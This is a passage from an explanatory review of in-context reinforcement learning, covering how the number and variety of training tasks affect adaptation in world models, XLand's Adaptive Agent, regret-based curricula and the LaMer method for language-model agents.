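In the training environments *B* is close to zero, so the bounds depend on the number of environments and the complexity of each. Suppose an environment has ten states that the agent can see directly and four actions, with *δ* = 0.05. The learning bound is then about 73/√*T*. Taking *α* as 1, the recognition bound is (|*E*| − 1)/(3√*T*), which is larger once there are more than about 220 environments, unless the environments are so similar that *D* caps it. With 20 states, that threshold rises to about 460. If training favours the mechanism with the smaller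 bound, training on many simple environments will favour learning and training on a few complex ones will favour recognition.

If *D* is tiny, one set of predictions works for every environment, so training does little to encourage either mechanism. The theory also suggests why adaptation to new environments can fade. Early in training, recognition works poorly because the stored models are inaccurate. Once they become accurate, the agent may come to rely mainly on recognition.

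These conclusions compare upper bounds on the errors, not the errors themselves, and the bounds are loose. In the ten-state example, guaranteeing a learning error below 0.1 would take about 535,000 steps of context. The recognition bound is also pessimistic because it assumes every wrong environment is as hard as possible to rule out. If the environments are clearly different, the context needed to identify one grows only with the logarithm of their number. The proof also assumes discrete states and a context that covers all states and actions evenly. The direction of the effects is therefore more believable than any particular crossover point.

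### Cart-poles and mazes

Wang, Chen and colleagues first tested the theory on the cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They varied gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the pole's length, either within a narrow range near the usual settings or within a much broader one. Every training set had 25.6 million steps, but the number of environments differed.

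Models trained on one or four environments predicted poorly outside their training environments. A model trained on 8,000 environments from the narrow range did only about as well as one trained on 16 from the broad range, and both did far worse than a model trained on 8,000 from the broad range. The best result therefore needed both a large number of environments and a broad range.

The broadly trained model adapted more slowly, however, and overtook the four-environment model only after about ten steps of context. Overtraining also hurt performance in new environments, where an early version of the four-environment model did considerably better than the final version, though it did worse in familiar ones.

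To estimate the error floor *B*, the researchers found the training environment whose true physics best predicted each of 130 new cart-poles, and measured the remaining error. The largest errors of the model trained on four environments were close to this floor, as they would be if it were choosing from stored environments. As the number of training environments grew, the largest errors fell further below the floor, which choosing a single stored environment can't explain.

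The second test used generated mazes with random layouts, wall textures, objects and camera positions. A model called L2World predicted the next image in recordings of an agent moving through a maze. Each training set contained 320 million frames, but the sets differed in the number of mazes (128 or 32,000) and the length of each recording (100 or 10,000 frames). The scores below are in decibels, where higher is better and a gain of 3 decibels cuts the squared error in half.

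| Training set | New mazes, 1 frame of context | New mazes, 10 frames | New mazes, 100 frames | New mazes, 10,000 frames | Familiar mazes, 10,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 mazes, long recordings | 17.54 | 19.43 | 20.96 | 21.52 | 26.00 |
| 32,000 mazes, long recordings | 16.37 | 21.24 | 23.17 | 24.65 | 25.05 |
| 128 mazes, short recordings | 18.01 | 18.63 | 19.00 | 19.63 | 21.77 |
| 32,000 mazes, short recordings | 18.45 | 19.24 | 19.63 | 20.31 | 20.48 |

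With long recordings, the model trained on 32,000 mazes did almost as well in new mazes as in familiar ones. The model trained on 128 mazes was slightly better in familiar mazes but had about twice the squared error in new ones. The 128-maze model was ahead after a single frame of context, so testing only at that point would have been misleading. With short recordings, training on 250 times as many mazes brought only a small gain, so diversity helped little without long contexts to learn from.

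The 128-maze model still improved by 4 decibels in new mazes as its context grew, so it may have learned something from the context as well as recognising familiar features. The two mechanisms are probably better seen as ends of a range. When the researchers shuffled some of the images in the context, predictions worsened more in the model trained on 32,000 mazes. This supports the general distinction, since it suggests that this model relied more on what the context contained.

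The broader training also transferred better. After further training on a small set of simulated houses, the model first trained on 32,000 mazes scored 21.89 in new houses when given 1,000 frames of context. The model first trained on 128 mazes scored 20.94, and a model with no maze training scored 19.74.

### From prediction to choosing actions

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, studied the number of tasks in decision problems, which require choosing actions and not just predicting, as world models do. Their generator, AnyMDP, creates small worlds with random rules for what each action does and what earns reward. Many randomly generated worlds are trivial, so AnyMDP makes exploration worthwhile by ordering the states so that random actions rarely reach the most valuable ones.

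OmniRL learned by imitation. Various policies, from poor to optimal, acted in each world, and at every step the model predicted the action an optimal policy would have taken. The worlds had few enough states for a program to calculate that action exactly. This training takes much less compute than learning by trial and error, but it supplies answers that an RL² agent would have to find for itself.

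The researchers made four training sets of 128,000 sequences each, drawn from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 different worlds, each with 16 states and five actions. They measured the percentage drop in the model's prediction error from the start of the context to the point where the error was lowest.

| Training worlds | Largest fall in error, new worlds | Steps of context for an 80% fall, new worlds | Steps of context for an 80% fall, familiar worlds | Training iterations before performance on new worlds peaked |
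|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.9% | never reached | 880 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 38.0% | never reached | never reached | 14,000 |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 3,900 | 2,400 | 72,000 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.8% | 5,100 | 5,200 | at least 80,000 |

The researchers stopped training on the two smallest sets when performance on new worlds began to fall, so those models might have done better on familiar worlds with more training.

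Most of the benefit came from increasing the number of training worlds from 1,000 to 10,000. Going from 10,000 to 128,000 hardly changed the best result in new worlds. It made adaptation equally fast in new and familiar worlds, but slower in both than before. The model trained on 100 worlds adapted to a familiar one in only 880 steps, about a sixth of what the most broadly trained model needed. A model that knows a small set of worlds has an advantage when the next task comes from that set, so a test that allows only a short time to adapt may rank a more general learner lower. Wang, Shao and colleagues therefore recommend judging such models at the end of a long context.

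The last column also shows that the ability fades, and that it fades later with more worlds. Ten times as many worlds made the peak come seven times later, and the next tenfold increase made it come five times later. The peak time therefore grew less than proportionally with the number of worlds, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found faster-than-proportional growth. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Wurgaft and colleagues measured when lookup becomes the dominant strategy, which may be much later than the peak in performance on new tasks.

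These figures measure how well the model predicted optimal actions in recorded data. The researchers also had a larger version of OmniRL choose its own actions in the game Frozen Lake. Without slippery ice, it scored 99.8 after 35 trials, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 100. Standard Q-learning, starting from scratch, scored 95.3 after 3,700 trials. On slippery ice, OmniRL scored 79.5 and Q-learning scored 96. OmniRL had not trained on either version of the game, but the researchers had to adjust the rewards for it to work well.

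A version of OmniRL trained on worlds from an older generator, Garnet, scored 75.1 and 31.3 on the same two games. It scored 0 on a pendulum task, where the AnyMDP version scored between 73 and 92 depending on gravity. Garnet's worlds are also random, but their valuable states are easier to find by chance. How a generator builds tasks can therefore matter as much as how many it produces.

So a threshold from one study can't serve as a target for another. For *XLand-100b*, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) collected complete learning histories from nearly 30,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, about as many as the larger regression threshold. They found that common methods for in-context reinforcement learning still struggled with new and diverse tasks. DeepMind's comparison of two XLand task pools is relevant to the same question for agents that learn from reward.

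### When the weights keep changing

In all these tests the weights stay fixed while the network faces new tasks. Seth and colleagues instead used Banyan, their grid world in which an agent combines objects, to study how diversity affects an agent that keeps training as its tasks change. The agent gets a different task after each attempt, and its memory lasts for only one attempt. It can remember what it has combined during that attempt, but any longer-term improvement has to come from changes to its weights.

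Agents first trained on one task distribution, then switched to a second with different layouts, objects or recipe structures. When the first had little diversity, success dropped sharply at the switch. As diversity increased, the drop shrank towards zero for all three kinds of variation. With more varied recipe structures, training on the second distribution also did less harm to performance on the first, or even improved it. More layouts or objects had no such visible effect, perhaps because an agent can keep using the same order of steps when only those change.

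In the main experiment, the agent trained on ten distributions in turn, for 100 million steps each. Each distribution contained *n* of the longest recipes, their simpler sub-recipes and *n* layouts. The researchers varied *n* from 1 to 256, so a distribution had up to 65,536 combinations of long recipe and layout.

With *n* = 16, the agent kept getting better at learning new distributions. Its success rate at the end of training on each one rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With *n* = 256, success stood at 0.79 at the end of the third distribution and had reached only 0.81 by the end of the tenth. Between these values of *n*, more diversity always meant a lower final score:

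| Long recipes and layouts per distribution (*n* of each) | Success at the end of the tenth distribution |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 0.81 |

One simple explanation is lack of practice. The number of training steps was the same for every *n*, so the agent practised each recipe about a sixteenth as much with *n* = 256 as with *n* = 16. The agent was also scored on the distribution it had just trained on, and 16 long recipes are much easier to memorise than 256.

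With *n* = 256, however, the agent's success on the first distribution rose from about 0.77 when training moved on to 0.93 after nine more distributions, with no further practice on the first. Lack of practice doesn't explain this improvement. The agent was evidently still learning something that applied to these tasks, and the network could score much higher than 0.81 on 256 recipes, but the agent's progress on the distribution it was currently practising had stalled.

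Seth and colleagues tried several remedies at high diversity:

- Continual backpropagation replaces a few of the network's least useful units at regular intervals, in case the network has lost its ability to learn.
- Replay adds 20% more training, spent on earlier distributions.
- A separate output layer for each distribution prevents a new distribution from overwriting the action choices learned for an old one.
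- A Transformer replaces the recurrent memory.
- Larger networks add capacity.

None of them restored continued improvement. With separate output layers, success also fell to about 0.1 at every switch before recovering, and the gain on the first distribution disappeared. That gain seems to depend on sharing one output layer across all the distributions.

The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, the 2D physics environment, where the researchers used up to 65,536 random tasks per distribution. Success rates were lower throughout, but agents with a moderate number of tasks kept improving from one distribution to the next, while those with the most tasks levelled off. By the end of the sequence, performance on the first distribution had fallen steeply for agents trained on one or 256 tasks per distribution, but had risen for those trained on 65,536. Kinetix has no recipes, so the effect isn't limited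 to Banyan's tree-shaped tasks.

The researchers suggest that at high diversity, the agent refines what it has learned about all the distributions and learns less about what is specific to the current one. They compare this to primacy bias, in which the features a network learns first keep influencing what it learns later. Their explanation fits the rise on the first distribution, but they haven't tested it directly. One test would be to give the agent more steps on each distribution as *n* grows, so that practice per recipe stays the same. If the plateau disappeared, lack of practice would be the better explanation.

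Most of the ten-distribution results come from three training runs per setting. The researchers tried the remedies one at a time, so a combination might still work. The networks were also tiny compared with current language models, and Seth and colleagues leave open whether a very large network would behave differently.

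## XLand and DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's 2021 XLand agent could attempt a huge range of games it had never seen, but its training didn't reward improvement over repeated attempts. For the 2023 Adaptive Agent, DeepMind added hidden rules to the environment and trained the agent on several trials of each task.

### XLand in 2021

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) build each XLand task from a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is the terrain and the starting position of everything in it. A program assembles the terrain from tiles such as ramps and raised floors, then adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. The game gives each player a goal. The co-players are one or two other agents, which may help, compete or get in the way.

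A goal is a logical statement made of simple relations called predicates. For example, near(purple sphere, opponent) is true whenever an opponent is close to a purple sphere. Other predicates cover seeing, holding and resting on a particular floor, and a goal can combine several of them with "and", "or" and "not". A player earns a reward of 1 for each step in which its goal is true and 0 otherwise. Hide and seek needs only one predicate per player. The seeker has to see the hider, and the hider has to stay out of the seeker's sight. Goals with three alternatives, each made of three predicates, allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

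The agent receives its own goal as input, but not the other players' goals. It doesn't receive its reward, so it has to judge from its camera whether the goal is met. When the researchers replaced the goal partway through an attempt, the agent did about as well as if it had started afresh with the new one, even though goals never changed mid-attempt during training.

Most random XLand tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so Stooke and colleagues filtered them. Their training program ran the agent and a random policy ten times each on every candidate task. It kept a task only if the random policy did badly and the agent reliably beat the random policy but seldom scored very well. The program trained several agents in parallel with different thresholds for these criteria and replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, so the thresholds changed during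 training. In one comparison, removing the filter lowered the score at the 10th percentile of tasks by about 65%.

The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. The rest were tasks that people couldn't solve either, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object. A task counted if the agent earned reward on even one step, so this figure measures breadth more than skill. The agent could also play hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which it had trained on.

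The agent sometimes experimented within a single two-minute attempt. In one puzzle, it had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other, so the purple cube had to go in the middle. The agent moved the cubes around and looked at them repeatedly, found a correct arrangement after about 50 seconds, and then left the cubes in place.

In another task, the agent had to lead a co-player onto a particular floor. The co-player was programmed to follow the agent, but the agent never experimented to discover this, so it failed. It succeeded after another 100 million training steps, which amount to about 154 days of play but took about 30 minutes on DeepMind's hardware because many copies of the task ran at once. On a range of hand-made tasks, the same amount of extra training raised the agent's score from 39% to 77% of a generous upper limit, while an agent trained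 from scratch reached 9%. Broad training had made later learning much faster, but that learning still required changing the agent's weights.

### Production rules in XLand 2.0

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes the second version of XLand. Its goals are simpler than before, each consisting of a single predicate that may be negated. This version adds production rules, each with a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it disappear and the new ones appear. For example, if the condition is near(yellow sphere, black cube) and the new objects are a purple cube and a black cube, bringing the sphere to the cube in effect turns the sphere into a purple cube.

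The environment can hide these rules in three ways. It can hide a whole rule, so the agent knows only that a rule exists. It can hide one object wherever it appears in the rules. Or it can name the objects in a condition but hide the relation between them, so the agent doesn't know, for example, whether they have to touch or only be near each other.

DeepMind's program builds tasks in much the same way as XLand-MiniGrid's. Each task has a goal, a chain of one to four rules that leads to it, up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules. At least 10⁴⁰ tasks are possible, and DeepMind generated a fixed pool of them in advance.

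In Wrong Pair Disappears, both rules are completely hidden, so the agent knows only its goal and that two rules exist. In an invented example, the world contains a yellow sphere, a purple pyramid and a black pyramid. Bringing the sphere near the purple pyramid creates the black cube that the agent has to hold, but bringing it near the black pyramid destroys the sphere and that pyramid.

1. In the first trial, the agent carries the sphere to the black pyramid. Both vanish, and the agent can't earn any reward before the trial ends.
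2. With the failure still in memory, the agent carries the sphere to the purple pyramid. The cube appears, and the agent earns reward for as long as it holds it.
3. In the third trial it goes straight to the right pair, gets the cube sooner and holds it for longer.

The Adaptive Agents Team recorded an episode in which the agent scored 0, 13 and 16 in three 20-second trials. The team describes the agent's behaviour as hypothesis-driven exploration. But trying the pairs in a fixed order could produce the same three trials, and the recordings don't show whether the result of one test changed which test came next.

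### Training the Adaptive Agent

Training follows the RL² scheme, with one to six trials per episode. The agent sees a small image from its own viewpoint, the goal, any visible parts of the rules, its last action and reward, and the time and number of trials left. Because it sees its reward, it can use that as evidence while it acts, which its predecessor could not do.

The Adaptive Agent's memory is a Transformer-XL, a kind of Transformer that stores its internal activity from earlier steps and refers back to it. The standard version can reach back 1,800 steps, just enough for six of the longest trials, which last 300 steps each. The learning algorithm, Muesli, also trains the network to predict rewards and the value of its situation up to four steps ahead. The version for single-player tasks had 353 million weights in total and trained for 100 billion steps.

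Large networks learned badly from scratch, so the team first trained a smaller agent, the teacher, with 76 million weights. For the first four billion steps of its own training, the larger agent chose its own actions, but the algorithm also pulled its action probabilities towards the teacher's for the same situation, a method called distillation. Without a teacher, a network with 533 million weights did much worse than one with 76 million, but with a teacher it did better.

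Distillation helped even when teacher and student were the same size and the comparison included the teacher's experience in the student's total, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. The team suspects that networks learn poor internal features early in training that are hard to unlearn, and that a student with a competent teacher avoids this. A third generation improved on the second, but by less.

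### Prioritised level replay and regret

The team tried two automatic curricula. The simpler one adapts the 2021 filter, comparing the agent with a policy that does nothing. The other, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of tasks that seem useful for the agent to practise. In the Adaptive Agent's version it works as follows:

1. With probability 0.8, the program draws a new task from the pool. The agent attempts it, but its weights don't change. The program gives the task a fitness score.
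2. If the archive has room, or if the new task's score is higher than the lowest score in it, the task goes in. The archive holds 1,000 tasks, and the lowest-scoring task drops out when it overflows.
3. With probability 0.2, the program instead draws a task from the archive and trains the agent on it for 30 trials. It favours tasks with high scores, and also tasks that it hasn't used for a while, because their scores may be out of date.

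The fitness score measures how wrong the agent's predictions of reward are. At each step it takes the size of the TD error, the gap that TD learning works to close:

|*r* + *γV*(next situation) − *V*(present situation)|

The program averages this over only the last trial of the episode. Errors in early trials are often large simply because the agent is exploring, whereas large errors in the last trial suggest that it still hasn't mastered the task.

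The program then compares the average with those of other tasks at the same trial number by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If third trials have a mean error of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a task with an error of 0.14 scores 2. Without this step, the archive would fill with short episodes, which tend to have larger errors in their last trial.

The fitness score stands in for regret, the central idea in a field called unsupervised environment design. The field's aim is to generate training environments, usually called levels, without knowing what the agent will face later. An agent's regret on a level is

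regret = return of the best possible policy on that level − return of the agent

Three invented levels show why this is useful:

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Solvable, but the agent usually fails | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that selects for high regret chooses the second level, whereas one that selects for low returns would choose the impossible level, from which the agent can learn nothing. One can treat training as a game in which the generator tries to raise the agent's regret and the agent tries to lower it. At an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the agent can solve every solvable level, provided the rewards meet certain conditions, such as that failing a level never earns more reward than solving one.

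Practical methods have to estimate regret because nobody knows the best policy for each level. PAIRED, an early method, trains a second agent, called the antagonist, and estimates regret as the difference between the two agents' returns. It rewards the level generator for making that difference large. Jiang found a weakness in this approach using a car-racing simulator, where the generator often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

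Prioritised level replay draws levels at random, instead of training a generator, and keeps those with high estimated regret. In its "robust" form, which the Adaptive Agent uses, the agent's weights change only on levels from the archive. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) explains that the equilibrium result applies because of this restriction, even though the agent trains on fewer levels. The paper also introduced a successor, ACCEL, which makes small random edits to high-regret levels. Its levels can start simple and grow more complex as the agent improves.

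The guarantees assume accurate estimates of regret, and later work casts doubt on the two most common estimates. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which an attempt went better than the agent predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the agent's best return so far on a level and subtracts its current estimate of the return. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task, spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved.

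A good score should peak at levels the agent solves some of the time. Maximum Monte Carlo scores did not correlate with this pattern, and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss did a little better, but was so noisy that it prioritized many levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the agent's value estimates are poor when it can see only part of the level. They had better results with a simpler rule, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. Kinetix also uses this rule, which doesn't need an estimate of regret.

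Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that both estimates tend to miss the hardest levels. Their example is a maze with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can walk round the door, but in a few it has to fetch the key first. An agent that can't yet do this will seldom beat its own predictions in those mazes and may have no successful attempt to compare itself with, so both estimates stay low. Their alternative compares the most promising point of an attempt with how the attempt turned out. They also found that replay methods fail in larger environments, where useful levels rarely come up by chance.

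Neither study tested the score that DeepMind used, the size of the TD error. This score rises when results are worse than predicted as well as when they are better, so it should be less likely to overlook failures. In Jiang's earlier comparison of scoring rules on two Procgen games, it was one of only two that helped consistently. The Adaptive Agents Team acknowledges that the score is flawed because TD errors tend to grow as the agent earns more reward. The team tried two alternatives based on the network's predictions of the future, but the TD error gave the best final results, which is the main argument for using it in XLand.

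### Results on held-out tasks

The main test used 1,000 generated tasks in worlds the agent had never seen. The team excluded any task whose combination of goal and rules appeared in the training pool. They also wrote 30 single-player tasks and 28 two-player tasks by hand, to cover situations that people find easy to understand. They averaged 50 runs for each task and number of trials.

Tasks differ in how much reward they offer, so the team gave a copy of the agent extra training on the test tasks and divided each score by that copy's best result on the same task. A score of 1 therefore means the agent did about as well as one trained on the task, which may still be less than the maximum possible.

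Scores in the last trial rose with the number of trials on more than 80% of the generated tasks. The conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* gives the size of the change:

| Measure | Episodes of 1 trial | Episodes of 13 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score at the 20th percentile of tasks | 0.04 | 0.61 |

The second row is more impressive because the agent at first earned almost nothing on those tasks. The gains also continued in episodes of eight and 13 trials, though training episodes had at most six. But the agent still scored 0.8 or less on 28% of the tasks after 13 trials.

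The team compared the Adaptive Agent with an agent trained in the same way, except that every episode had only one trial. The two did about equally well on the first trial, so learning to adapt hadn't made the Adaptive Agent worse at the first attempt. The one-trial agent's scores over several trials would be more informative, since it trained on the same variety of tasks without the incentive to learn across trials. The published comparison gives only its first-trial score.

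The Adaptive Agent's first-trial scores were almost identical whether the episode had one trial or eight. It was told how many trials were left, so it could have given up reward in the first trial to learn more for the other seven, but it apparently didn't. The team says this may be the best policy for these tasks or a limitation of the training, which discounts later reward. In a task like Wrong Pair Disappears, learning for later trials hardly conflicts with earning reward now, because the agent can't earn anything until it finds the right pair. These results are therefore weak evidence that it would give up immediate reward to learn, which RL² failed to do in Norman and Clune's experiments.

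### People, partners and demonstrations

The claim of "human-timescale" adaptation comes from a comparison with 100 people on the 30 hand-made single-player tasks. Each person first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and the kinds of rules. They then played each test task in a single session of one, two, three, five or eight trials, because their memory of the task couldn't be wiped for a second session. That left an average of about 19 people for each combination of task and number of trials.

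Median scores rose with more trials for both people and the agent, and on most tasks the agent improved at least as steeply. But the people reported a delay between their inputs and the game's response, which may have lowered their scores. To allow for this, the team also rescaled each group's scores relative to its own best. On that scale, the agent's curve lay above the human one. Rescaling removes any difference in how well the two groups played, so this result supports only the claim about how quickly the agent improves.

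The comparison has another weakness. The team held these hand-made tasks out of training, but chose the training settings for its best agent partly by how well agents adapted to them.

People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, but the agent couldn't. In this task, two objects have to come together but are destroyed if the player touches or lifts them, so the player has to push them with a third object. The team notes that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand. The agent could solve a version of Small Workstation that people couldn't. That version has no hidden rules but requires very precise handling of eight objects at the top of a plateau.

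To study cooperation, the team trained a separate agent on an equal mixture of one-player and two-player tasks, with earlier versions of itself as partners. It improved with experience on almost 90% of held-out two-player tasks. In the task Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly, two players separated by a wall have to pass three objects across it in the right order. Two copies of the agent explored at first, then settled into a division of labour. During training, both players received the same reward, which did not depend on who did what.

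On 216 tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of the agent did far better than one copy paired with a partner that acted at random. The team takes this as a sign that the copies share the work. But the random partner may have caused some of the gap by getting in the way, since it can knock objects away or set off the wrong rule. A motionless partner would have been a useful extra comparison.

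The agent can also learn from a trial that another player controls. In one experiment, a copy with extra training on the test tasks played the first trial while the Adaptive Agent received the observations and then took over. Although the Adaptive Agent's training contained no expert demonstrations, its median score was higher with the demonstration than without it, but still below the demonstrator's.

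Demonstrations helped most with short routes and with solutions that needed one or two rules. When a solution needed three or more, the agent tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. In one task it had to fetch a yellow cube but tended to go to a black one out of habit from training. A demonstration corrected this at once. Human demonstrations gave similar results on six tasks. They didn't help the agent solve Spacer Tool, which even the copy with extra training couldn't solve.

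### Which ingredients mattered

The team varied one part of its method at a time. Settings differ between experiments, so scores from one can't be compared with those from another.

The type of memory made a large difference. With a plain recurrent network, the agent failed to adapt. Giving the same kind of network access to 64 stored moments recovered most of the Transformer's performance. All three networks were the same size, so the plain network probably had trouble retrieving earlier events. Recurrent memory had been enough for RL² on slot machines, where a few running totals summarise everything relevant. In XLand, the agent may need to recall one event from several hundred steps earlier.

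Which tasks an agent trained on, and when, also clearly mattered. An agent trained on tasks drawn uniformly from the pool did far worse than agents trained with either prioritised level replay or a simpler filter, both on the first trial and on later ones. Prioritised level replay beat the filter, mostly in longer episodes. Both curricula moved from simple tasks to ones with more rules, though neither was programmed to do so.

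Larger networks scored higher, especially in longer episodes and on the tasks where scores were lowest. They also took more computation to run, and when total computation was held equal, the best network had about 141 million weights, well below the largest. Scores in five-trial episodes also kept rising as the memory's theoretical reach grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though those episodes last at most 1,500 steps. The memory reaches the oldest steps only indirectly, through summaries of summaries, and the agent seems to make better use of moments it has stored explicitly.

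The team compared the pool of 25 billion tasks with a pool of 200 million, made by combining 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. Training on the larger pool gave higher scores, mainly on the harder tasks, and the gap was wider for the larger of the two networks tested. The team suggests that large networks are more likely to overfit a small pool.

Even the smaller pool, with 200 million tasks, held far more than either agent could use. Each agent trained for 25 billion steps, and each task took at least 30 trials of at least 75 steps, so neither agent can have trained on more than about 11 million tasks. A more likely explanation for the difference between them is that the agent with the smaller pool saw each world and each game about ten times as often. If so, what matters is the number of games (50,000 against 500,000) or the number of worlds (4,000 against 50,000). The experiment can't separate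 these effects, because both numbers changed together.

A further experiment kept the number of tasks roughly constant but set them all in one empty room, with 5,000 arrangements of objects instead of 4,000 different worlds. Agents trained in the room did worse once their networks grew beyond 112 million weights, while the scores of agents trained across many worlds were still rising at 175 million. This is the closest the team came to testing a less diverse environment. But the two sets of agents had different teachers, and the team tested each set in the kind of world it had trained in, so the comparison is only suggestive.

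The length of training episodes also limited how long agents kept improving. Agents trained on episodes of up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. The team then raised the maximum to 24 trials and stored only some of the steps, so that the memory covered four times as much experience. With both changes, the agent continued to adapt in episodes of more than 30 minutes. Longer training episodes helped even without the extra memory, but extending the memory alone did not help.

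### What the experiments leave open

The largest gap is that no agent trained on a small number of games. Even the smaller pool had 50,000 games, so the comparison shows that a very large variety is better than a large one, but not how little variety would be enough or whether an agent trained on 50 games would adapt at all. Training agents on 50, 500 and 5,000 games, with the same number of steps, memory and teacher, would help answer these questions.

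Most of the comparisons also rest on a single training run for each setting. The team justified this by training five copies of one version from different random starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores was at most 0.04 at the median and 0.02 at the 20th percentile, much less than the differences in the experiments. This suggests that single runs are reliable for the standard design, but altered designs, such as a plain recurrent network or an agent trained without a curriculum, might vary more from run to run.

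"Held-out" has a limited meaning here as well. The test tasks use the same shapes, the same three colours and the same few relations as the training tasks. The program rejected exact copies of training games, but a test game could still differ from one by a single colour. The agent has to discover rules in combinations it hasn't met, but it has already learned what a rule is, what it can be made of, and that there may be dead ends. In Bayesian terms, its prior covers the test tasks very well. It can fail when the prior covers a task badly, as with Spacer Tool, whose solution is rare in training.

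Independent checks are difficult because XLand isn't public. The poor results of Nikulin and colleagues' agent in XLand-MiniGrid aren't evidence against the full method, because that agent had a plain recurrent memory, which also failed in DeepMind's comparison. Researchers have made more progress on the curriculum. Rutherford and colleagues tested their *p*(1 − *p*) rule in four environments, including XLand-MiniGrid, and it outperformed random sampling, prioritised level replay and ACCEL.

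## Adaptation to unfamiliar environments in language-model agents

The Adaptive Agent learned about objects, rules and dead ends only in XLand, so its skill in a new game must have come from DeepMind's training. The skills of agents built on large language models are harder to trace, because before such a model plays its first game, it has learned to predict an enormous amount of text, including game manuals, puzzle solutions and accounts of people working things out by trial and error. It can also already adapt in context, as Sawyer and colleagues showed with simple tasks.

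ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent reads descriptions and types commands, gives an idea of how large this head start can be. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, a small language model called Qwen3-4B completed 91.9% of the tasks that involved picking something up and putting it somewhere else, with only a prompt to guide it. It completed 42.8% of those where it had to cool an object first. An agent starting from random weights would have had to learn what a fridge is for. When a language-model agent copes with an unfamiliar environment, then, its training in other environments may deserve only part of the credit. (Whether all that text counts as experience of diverse environments is a further question.)

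### LaMer and written memory

The same study applied the idea behind RL² to language models. Its method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three trials at a task, all from the same starting position, and ends the episode when one succeeds. After a failed trial, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The reflection goes into the context, normally with a record of the earlier trials. This text serves as the agent's memory, as the recurrent network's internal activity does in RL².

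In training, an action in trial *k* gets credit for

(reward still to come in trial *k*) + *γ* × (reward in trial *k* + 1) + *γ*² × (reward in trial *k* + 2)

where *γ* is normally 0.6. Suppose a click in Minesweeper sets off a mine and loses the first trial, but the agent remembers where the mine was and wins the second. The losing click then earns about 0.6 of the reward for the win. If *γ* were 0, it would earn nothing. The reflection gets credit from the next trial too, so training favours notes that help.

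The main comparison used Minesweeper, Webshop (a simulated online shop) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle in which nothing is hidden). The strongest baseline was the same model trained with the same algorithm, but with reward counted separately for each attempt. It made 24 independent attempts at each training task, while LaMer played eight episodes of up to three trials. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

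| Task | Training | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary RL | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary RL | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Ordinary RL | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer was ahead of the baseline, which had ordinary training, by 12 points in Sokoban, 19 in Minesweeper and 14 in Webshop. The untrained model never scored above 13% on any of them. The figures imply that after failing a Minesweeper board once, LaMer won on the second attempt 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the baseline. Ordinary training had made the baseline's attempts much more alike, so a retry often repeated the same mistake.

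These scores are cumulative, though, and would rise for any agent that varied its play. An agent with no memory and a 44% chance of solving any board on each attempt would solve 69% of boards within two attempts and 83% within three, more than LaMer did. The comparison is a little unfair to LaMer, because real boards differ in difficulty and the ones left after a failure tend to be harder. Still, the rising scores don't by themselves show that the agent learned from its failures.

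Changing what the agent remembered gives better evidence. LaMer solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when its memory held only the record of earlier trials, and 56.4% when it held only the reflections. Reflections also beat the record by 11 points in Minesweeper and 3.5 in Webshop, and in all three environments they did slightly better alone than combined with the record. So the content of the memory clearly matters. An agent trained the same way but with an empty memory would have shown how much of the gain comes simply from trying again.

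LaMer's lower first-attempt scores in Minesweeper and Webshop could mean that it gives up some early reward to gather information, which the Adaptive Agent didn't seem to do. But LaMer also trained on fewer first attempts, eight per task compared with the baseline's 24, and that alone might explain the lower scores.

In ALFWorld, an agent trained with LaMer and one trained with ordinary RL practiced on the same four kinds of household task and were tested on two others. The LaMer agent completed 81.0% of the cooling tasks, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary RL agent, and 50.2% of the tasks involving two objects, compared with 36.0%. Since both agents had the same training tasks, the improvement came from the way LaMer counts reward and keeps notes rather than from more varied training.

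### What counts as a new environment

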